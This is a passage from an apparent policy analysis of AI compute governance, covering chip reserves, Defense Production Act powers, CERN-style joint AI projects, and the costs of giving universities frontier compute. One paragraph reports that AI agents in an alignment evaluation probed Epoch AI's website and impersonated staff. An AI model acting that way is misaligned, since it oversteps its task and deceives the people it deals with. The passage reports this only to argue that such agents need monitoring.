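From the first review onwards, the company has three quarters of the chips it wanted, but at its fast rate of growth this would put it only about two and a half months behind. If its fleet doubled once a year instead, the delay would be slightly longer, at 2.7 months. Even if the reserve never released the half it held, the company in the table would be less than six months behind. The reserve would have to hold every new chip for a year to delay the company by a year, which is the delay Larsen and Dean hope to achieve with a cap on research.

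Companies would also increase their orders. A company that wanted 100,000 chips immediately could order 200,000 and receive half. If factories were already at full capacity, not every company could do this, so the richest would get more of the chips that the reserve let through. To prevent this, the reserve would have to limit each company's orders, which would give it even more power over the industry.

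A reserve would favour developers that already have large fleets. Suppose developer A has 200,000 chips, B has 100,000, and each orders another 100,000. A would normally end up with 1.5 times as many chips as B. If the reserve holds half of each order, A has 250,000 and B has 150,000, or 1.67 times as many. A larger lead may give A more time to test, but also makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

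### Lending the held chips to academics

Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve could recover some of its costs by using the held chips for graphics rendering, less risky AI projects or a joint public project. It could also lend them to academics for the six months. If the five leading developers' total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents grew 2.7-fold a year, it would rise by about 3.9 million in six months. The reserve would hold nearly 2 million of those, which is more than OpenAI's estimated fleet, and 1% of the reserve would be over three times as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

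A careless loan from the reserve could speed up the companies that the reserve was meant to slow down. A team that had 50,000 H100-class chips for six months and ran them at 40% of their theoretical speed could do about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the 2023 US reporting threshold. If the team used the chips to find and publish a better training method, those companies could use the method too. The lending rule would therefore need a limit on compute per project and a preference for safety research.

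Lending would also be expensive. At the price xAI paid for Colossus's hardware, about $35,000 a chip, 2 million chips would cost $70 billion. Newer chips do more per dollar, so the actual cost might be lower, but the same progress reduces the value of chips already bought. If operations per dollar double every two to two and a half years, the chips would lose roughly 13–16% of their value in six months, or $9–11 billion. That is more than three times the $2.6 billion proposed for a full NAIRR. The reserve might lose much less in a shortage, when chip prices fall more slowly, but its own purchases could also raise the price it paid.

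The reserve would also have to decide when it was safe to release more chips. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar problem for a treaty that limits training compute. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. An expert panel could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it, and companies would have an incentive to meet the panel's conditions only on paper. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The reserve could do something similar by publishing the safety measures it wanted to see before the next review, as Sastry and colleagues also suggest.

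### Legal powers in the United States

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives the US government some power over chip supply. Section 101, printed in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. If Nvidia had promised its next 50,000 chips to a cloud company and the government placed a priority order for 10,000, Nvidia would have to fill the government's order first. The government would still have to pay. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, the Act doesn't typically allow it to seize companies.

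Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and as written these powers closely resemble a reserve and a quota. The Commerce Department's rules, in eCFR's *Types of allocation orders*, include a "set-aside", which requires a company to reserve materials or capacity for later priority orders. Parallel rules for transport, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also define directives and allotments. A directive can require a company to reduce production or divert materials to another purpose, and an allotment sets the maximum quantity for a specific use.

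But the Act restricts these powers in the civilian market. To control the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that defence needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship. President Trump made these findings for masks, ventilators and other medical supplies in 2020. President Biden later authorised officials to control the distribution of ingredients for infant formula under the same section of the U.S. Code. AI chips may well be scarce and critical, but holding them in reserve to slow AI progress would not meet a defence need for chips.

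Lending chips to academics could also be hard to justify. Each allocation order needs start and end dates and a certification that it is for national defence use, according to the eCFR. A six-month loan would meet the first requirement. Research on defending power grids against AI-assisted hacking might meet the second, because Congress has widened the meaning of national defence to cover preparation for domestic emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains. A general programme for university researchers probably wouldn't.

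Ordinary purchases are legally much simpler if Congress supplies the money. The Defense Production Act also allows loans, direct purchases and promises to buy. In April 2026 Trump used this part of the Act to support energy infrastructure, according to Blackmon's *Trump DPA Orders Shift Energy Dominance Agenda Into High Gear*. More electricity would help data centres, but these orders didn't cover chips.

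Congress could also tax chips and spend the money on academics. A 1% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $1 billion if sales stayed the same, enough to rent about 57,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. Universities could spend some of the money on staff. A tax this small would hardly affect the race between companies.

Taking chips without paying would be the weakest option legally. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a federal raisin reserve that required growers to hand over 47% of one year's crop without guaranteed payment. A compute reserve that took half of each chip order on similar terms would very likely lose in court. A president would also need legal authority to take the chips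 at all. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War because he lacked such authority.

| Legal means | Use for computing so far | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Support for semiconductor manufacturing, and a 2023 order requiring AI developers to report safety tests, since repealed | Allocating AI chips to academics or holding them back to slow AI |
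| Purchase | Public supercomputers such as Nexus | Buying most of the world's new AI chips |
| Taxation | General taxes pay for public machines | A special tax on AI compute to fund academics |
| Taking property with compensation | No established precedent for AI chips | Whether a duty to give academics cloud time counts as a taking |

Recent disputes show how a government might stretch these powers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to gain wider use of Anthropic's models against the company's wishes. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said nobody had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In November, *US defense officials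 considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* (Haslam, 2026) described a report that officials had considered using the Act to get Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned.

Neither dispute was about chip supply, but they give some support to the criticism in *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) that the law is a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. A government that controlled most new AI chips could put far more pressure on a company than it can now.

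### What a "CERN for AI" could be

Governments could also pool money and chips in a joint public project. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory where countries share machines that few could afford alone. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts behind the phrase. For the AI race, the main difference between them is whether the project trains frontier models.

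| Project | What it does | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facility | Gives many research teams time on large machines | Unchanged, unless one team gets enough compute to compete |
| Safety laboratory | Studies how to understand and control AI systems | Unchanged, unless it starts training frontier models of its own |
| Single frontier project | Trains frontier models for its members | Adds one if companies carry on, or removes several if it replaces them |

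A shared facility would benefit academics most directly and is the closest to what CERN does. A safety laboratory could lower the safety tax for everyone if companies adopted its methods. A single frontier project could change the race far more, but it might leave academics with less freedom than they have today.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. The partners would first promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.

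Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, for a set period. Once it moved on to newer chips, the partnership could sell the old ones to licensed companies and public bodies. Companies outside the project would be a chip generation behind, though no law would ban private frontier training. Belfield expects this to reduce the number of frontier projects in the United States and allied countries from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". During the pilot, though, the number could rise by one.

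In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a fixed amount of compute. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models, and move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, presents the same plan as a way to study powerful AI without pressure from rivals.

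Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, which would now rule out some academic work. The largest Apertus model, for example, took about six times that much. Academics who wanted to train such a model would have to join MAGIC or use its optional "compute bank", which would provide remote access to chips and monitor how they were used. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit to fall as developers learned to build better models with less compute, so it could rule out more academic projects.

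### Projects under way

The European Union has compared its planned gigafactories, which would be shared facilities, to CERN. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a Commission spokeswoman called the comparison symbolic and said the initiative was normally for EU countries. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could therefore be left out. The article puts the gigafactories' budget at €200 billion, ten times the fund the Commission announced for them.

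CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to work with the French company Mistral AI on a model for particle physics. According to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model for physics*, the partners have signed a statement of intent but haven't disclosed a budget or timetable. Flare would learn from billions of simulated particle collisions. The collaboration would neither replace a frontier developer nor add one. A single project on the scale that Belfield or Hausenloy and colleagues describe is still only a proposal.

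### The case for pooling

Pooling could remove much of the pressure to release models too early, since a project with no close rival can take longer to test. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues, going from five fully informed teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. That change in the number of teams roughly corresponds to combining the leading American developers while one foreign rival remains.

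A single project could also pay once for safety tests and defences that several companies might otherwise each pay for, and do the work more thoroughly. Sastry and colleagues point out that each extra developer may need its own expensive safety and security measures. Governments could also impose stricter security. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or malicious employees from stealing its models. Government-level security would mean intrusive background checks and a ban on personal devices, which might slow research and put off recruits.

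Sharing reduces the variety of approaches that developers try, so they may miss a safety method that one of them would have found working separately. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralisation could limit innovation. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, though this would make security and control harder.

Supporters also argue that a public project would be more legitimate, because elected governments answer to voters, while a company can make decisions that affect everyone without asking anyone outside it. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria and, in his own judgment, ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility.

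### Concentrated power and slow decisions

A single project would also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an oppressive government could gain a monopoly over the technology. Belfield replies that rising costs already limit frontier training to a handful of companies, and that courts, legislatures, allies and corporate partners could hold a joint project to account. Allies and companies could also leave the project if they objected to its decisions.

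That reply is only partly convincing. Today, a customer or employee who distrusts one developer can switch to another. If one project had first claim on all the best chips, an ally or company that left would lose access to them. Threatening to leave would then be much less effective, just when members most needed that threat.

Joint decisions could also be slow. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, majority votes, and votes weighted by financial contribution, and concludes that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its partners. That would be faster, but it would weaken the claim that shared governance made the project legitimate. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get limited access, but that programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

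### A new race between blocs

Belfield's project would exclude China because the risk of espionage would be too high. China might respond by racing harder. American allies could also become rivals if the United States left them out, since they have much of the chip supply chain and could start their own project. Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade so many partners to join a surprise attack. The project could also share redacted risk assessments with China to reassure it.

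Pooling helps much less if it turns commercial rivals into hostile blocs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if μ is still 2 and every team knows the others' capability, the chance of disaster is about 45% with five moderately hostile companies (e = 0.5). Combining them into two bitterly hostile blocs (e = 1) reduces it only to 42%. If the companies had been slightly less hostile (e = 0.4), combining them would raise the chance of disaster from 39% to 42%.

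MAGIC would avoid this problem by including both the United States and China, but Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible. Finke also considers a single global project as a way to resume AI development after an international limit. Such a project would need unprecedented coordination and could become very powerful.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival countries could start with small contributions to a joint project and increase them as trust grows. The more each country contributed, the harder it would be to hide a separate project of similar size. A safety laboratory or a shared facility would be easier to start with than a frontier project, because no country would have to give up its own developers.

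## Practical limits on moving compute to universities

Even if a government had the money and legal power to give academics compute, they might still be unable to do frontier research with it, mainly because frontier training runs are so large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and still lists it as the largest known run. In training, an H100-class chip sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of its theoretical maximum. A machine with 5,400 such chips, about the size of Isambard-AI, would need a little over seven years to repeat the run. Finishing in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips.

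Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 5,400 chips for 5.2 years or 114,000 chips for 90 days. The two estimates are consistent only if each chip sustained about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second, which is high but possible. Both rely largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague, so the time needed on 5,400 chips can only be narrowed to five to seven years.

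No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, but some of them probably took more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take the 5,400 chips about 37 years.

Nobody would start a seven-year run, because a team that started later could use better chips and methods. If these improvements triple the productivity of each dollar of compute every year, the value of a t-year run that must finish on a fixed date is proportional to t·3^(−t), since the run is limited to the chips and methods available when it began. This value is highest for a run of about 11 months. A seven-year run would be worth about a hundredth as much as an 11-month run with the same monthly cost and end date.

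A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that these experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and sees the same pattern at other companies. Even if a university's experiments took only as much compute as its final run, its 5,400 chips would need nearly 15 years for the whole project.

### Public budgets and company budgets

Comparisons of public and private spending on compute can mix different kinds of spending. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the $30 million that Congress approved for NAIRR in the 2026 fiscal year with about $690 billion of planned capital investment by the largest cloud companies, a ratio of roughly 1 to 23,000. But the $30 million funds a programme for one year and excludes donated compute and separately funded machines like Nexus, while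 the $690 billion is for buildings and equipment that will last for years.

A fairer comparison is between capital investments. The cloud companies are investing about 2,600 times as much as Britain plans to spend on expanding AIRR, which is roughly $270 million a year. At the price xAI paid for Colossus's hardware, 160,000 chips would cost $5.6 billion, more than four times the cost of the whole British expansion.

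The gap in annual compute spending is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of NAIRR's $30 million about every seven hours. The proposed full NAIRR would have cost about $430 million a year, or 1% of Anthropic's annualized spending.

Renting the chips for a single training run would be cheaper than buying them, but still very expensive. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, assuming rents of about $2 per chip-hour. By mid-October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that price, the same run would cost about $670 million.

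### What has to come with the chips

Most campuses could not supply the power that frontier compute needs. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 draws up to 700 watts, that switches and other equipment roughly double this, and that cooling and power conversion add another 20%. This comes to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so 5,400 chips need 9 megawatts at peak and 160,000 chips need about 270 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

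Large runs also break down often. If each chip has a fault that stops the run once every five years on average, a run on 5,400 chips would stop about every eight hours, and one on 160,000 chips about every 16 minutes. Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the last copy. If the larger run saved only once an hour, it would hardly ever reach the next save. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model's state can take up more than ten terabytes, so the machine needs very fast storage as well as fast links between its chips.

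Software can handle many of these faults, but Besiroglu and colleagues note that engineers often have to fix them by hand. Splitting a model across thousands of chips is also difficult, and the tools for it tend to be new and custom-built. Doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams, so few universities have staff who specialise in either kind of work.

Hiring engineers would add little to the cost of renting a large amount of compute. Twenty engineers at $350,000 each, about what OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists, would cost $7 million a year. That is about 5% of the $130 million or so it would cost to rent 5,400 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour. But a university would find it hard to pay an engineer more than most of its professors, and grants of machine time often include nothing for salaries. A national computing centre with its own pay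 scale could employ the engineers and lend them to projects.

A big run also needs long, uninterrupted use of the machine. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A run of that size would occupy all 5,400 chips for 16 weeks, and hundreds of other projects would have to wait. If the operator gave the team a tenth of the machine instead, the run would take about three years.

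### People and data as limits

Most AI researchers don't want to train a frontier model, and compute may not be what limits their work. In the 2022 survey, Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how often in the previous two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of compute, data or people. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Lack of compute had more effect on projects already under way. Some 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for this reason, and respondents did so about as often as they revised projects for lack of people.

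A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that most academic respondents did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry. More respondents wanted government grants than any other kind of help, though many also wanted compute. CSET concludes that governments should combine compute with policies to develop talent, and warns that large public machines could widen existing inequalities in who uses compute.

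The survey by Gelles and colleagues received 410 complete and 123 partial replies from a list of about 31,000 people, a response rate of less than 2%, so the respondents may not be typical. Of the respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next one. The growth in training runs since then suggests that many of them underestimated its future importance.

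Newer British surveys don't show whether researchers' priorities have changed. None of the results Salmon describes ranks compute against staff or data. Salmon reports that nearly half of the compute users surveyed by Technopolis use local or private clusters, and that national facilities provide just under a third of the compute academics use, though Technopolis warns that its sample probably overrepresented users of national machines. Technopolis also found that the use of AI in research, or at least references to it, had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. Many researchers in these fields are new to large-scale computing and may need an engineer's help more than thousands of chips.

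### Protecting model weights on a campus

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the whole training run. Someone could send the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model off campus in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second research network. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives staff a reasonable chance of noticing it.

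Such a limit works only if the operator also controls who can read the weights, checks the software that runs next to them, records every access, and vets staff and visitors. Universities are open by design. They admit students from many countries, let visitors connect their own laptops, and build fast networks for sending large datasets to colleagues elsewhere. If even AI companies can't reliably prevent theft, as Belfield judged, an ordinary campus would probably do worse.

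How much security matters depends on what the academics plan to publish. The makers of Apertus always intended to release its weights, so they had little reason to fear theft, though they still had to guard against tampering. Security is much more important if a university holds a company's unreleased model or trains one that is too dangerous to release. In those cases, other scientists can't repeat an experiment without access to the model, and a security review may delay the paper. Strict vetting could also exclude some foreign students, who do much of the work in many laboratories.

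A separate secure site would let the rest of the campus stay open. Academics could travel there or send requests to the model from their own offices, as they would under structured access. This arrangement would probably suit a few well-funded safety groups better than hundreds of small projects.

Laboratories that study AI agents have to contain the agents as well as prevent theft. Epoch AI describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but didn't reach any private data. A university that gave many more teams the compute to run such agents would need people to monitor the agents.

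### Whether companies would replace the chips

Moving chips from a company to universities slows the company only until it buys more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 3,700 a day. At that pace, OpenAI could replace 5,400 chips in about 1.5 days and 160,000 in about six weeks.

The loss would matter less over time even if OpenAI never replaced the chips. Suppose OpenAI planned to quadruple its fleet in a year, lost 10% of its current chips once, and still made all its planned purchases. It would end the year with only 2.5% fewer chips than planned. A rule that also took 10% of every new delivery would keep the fleet 10% smaller than planned, but at that growth rate the company would be only about four weeks behind.

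Replacing compute is harder when chips are scarce, as they were for much of 2026. In May, CNAS described chip production as the tightest limit on new AI computing capacity. TSMC was running its production lines for the most advanced AI chips at or above planned capacity, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. The three large memory makers had sold most of their 2026 supply, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Even older chips became more expensive to rent. Rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

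The rental market then weakened in November. Rents for Nvidia's newer B300 fell 7% from $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. New American export rules had left some Asian data centres without the Chinese customers they expected. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% within weeks.

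World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies were reselling compute they had over-ordered, but that the main rental indices had stayed fairly stable. Those indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies, so they may not reflect what the largest buyers pay. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in mid-November, still says demand exceeds supply. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because new chips can be scarce while some companies have spare rented time. A few weeks of falling rental prices are not enough to show that the shortage is over.

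Even in a shortage, the leading developers could probably replace the compute transferred to universities by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the leaders still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Smaller AI companies and universities without a public allocation would lose chips instead. If the leaders' share keeps rising, they will have fewer customers to outbid, and a transfer will slow them more than it would today.

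Public purchases would also compete with companies for chips, though the effect on price would be small. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would grow by about 27 million in a year, and a public order for 160,000 would take 0.6% of the new supply. If supply couldn't expand to meet the order and other buyers responded to prices as companies do in the quota example, the price would rise by about 1.2%. Five European gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would raise it by nearly 4%, which companies could easily absorb.

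Funders could avoid most of this competition by taking over leases that other companies no longer want. They could also ask for older chips. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip did. Companies might give up older chips more willingly than new ones, but they would still want payment, since rents for even six-year-old A100s rose after January 2026. Either approach would give academics useful machines and hardly slow the leading developers.

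### Who ends up with the machine time

The people who lobby hardest for public compute may not be the ones whose use of it would most benefit the public. In CSET's survey, the heaviest users of compute were the most eager to have more. They also tend to know which machines to ask for and can show the experience that reviewers look for. A scheme that consulted mainly these researchers would probably buy a few large clusters and give the same researchers most of the computing time. The people best able to judge proposed projects often have ties to AI companies, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few competent reviewers.

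A list of approved topics helps only if its categories are narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to support safety research, open models for neglected needs such as tropical diseases, and uncertain research with a high potential reward. Almost any capability project could fit the last category. A funder could instead ask applicants why a company wouldn't pay for the work, and reject those without a good answer.

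Academic grants could also end up subsidising spin-off companies. In the earlier example, a small company with a British grant of 1.4 million chip-hours had to contribute $3.4 million of its own. Its founders could try to avoid this by applying as academics, training the model at the university and setting up the company afterwards. The public would then have paid for the most expensive part of the product, and a scheme meant for open research would have helped create another commercial developer. A funder could require such a team to publish its results, or to repay the market value of the compute if it sold a product based on those results within, say, three years.

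Some recipients might sell their time. At $2.74 an hour, 1.4 million chip-hours are worth about $3.8 million, and the trade in unwanted leases shows that buyers exist. A secret resale would be hard to spot from usage figures alone, because the chips would be just as busy. It could also break export rules. The Business Times reports that the US government has announced a coming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to chips they can't buy. Operators could tie accounts to named people, compare jobs with the approved proposal, and cut off projects that don't match. These risks are inferred from recipients' incentives, not from reports of abuse at AIRR or NAIRR, and they grow with the size of each grant.

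### Research that a realistic amount of compute could support

Many useful studies need far less compute than a frontier run. The table's figures are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and six operations per parameter per token.

| Research aim | Approximate chip-hours | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| See whether further training on 1 billion tokens weakens the safeguards of an open 70-billion-parameter model | 290 | The university itself |
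| Compare two training methods on 7-billion-parameter models, with ten runs of 140 billion tokens each | 82,000 | An ordinary public grant |
| Train an open model for neglected languages on the scale of Apertus | 4.4 million | A national machine, through a special allocation |
| Train a model on the scale of GPT-4 | 15 million | A national machine of 5,400 chips, for 16 weeks |
| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 | 250–350 million | A leading developer |

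A realistic reallocation could support much work at the first two levels and an occasional project at the third. This would include much of the research that Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to support, such as work on interpretability and robustness. Some of this research is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, so academics can test released models far more thoroughly than on the same budget a few years ago.

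A training run on the scale of GPT-4 is possible but hard to justify. It would use as much compute as nearly 180 of the method comparisons in the table and produce a model far smaller than current frontier models. It might still be worthwhile if academics saved and published checkpoints from every stage of training and used them to study a behaviour that smaller models don't show.
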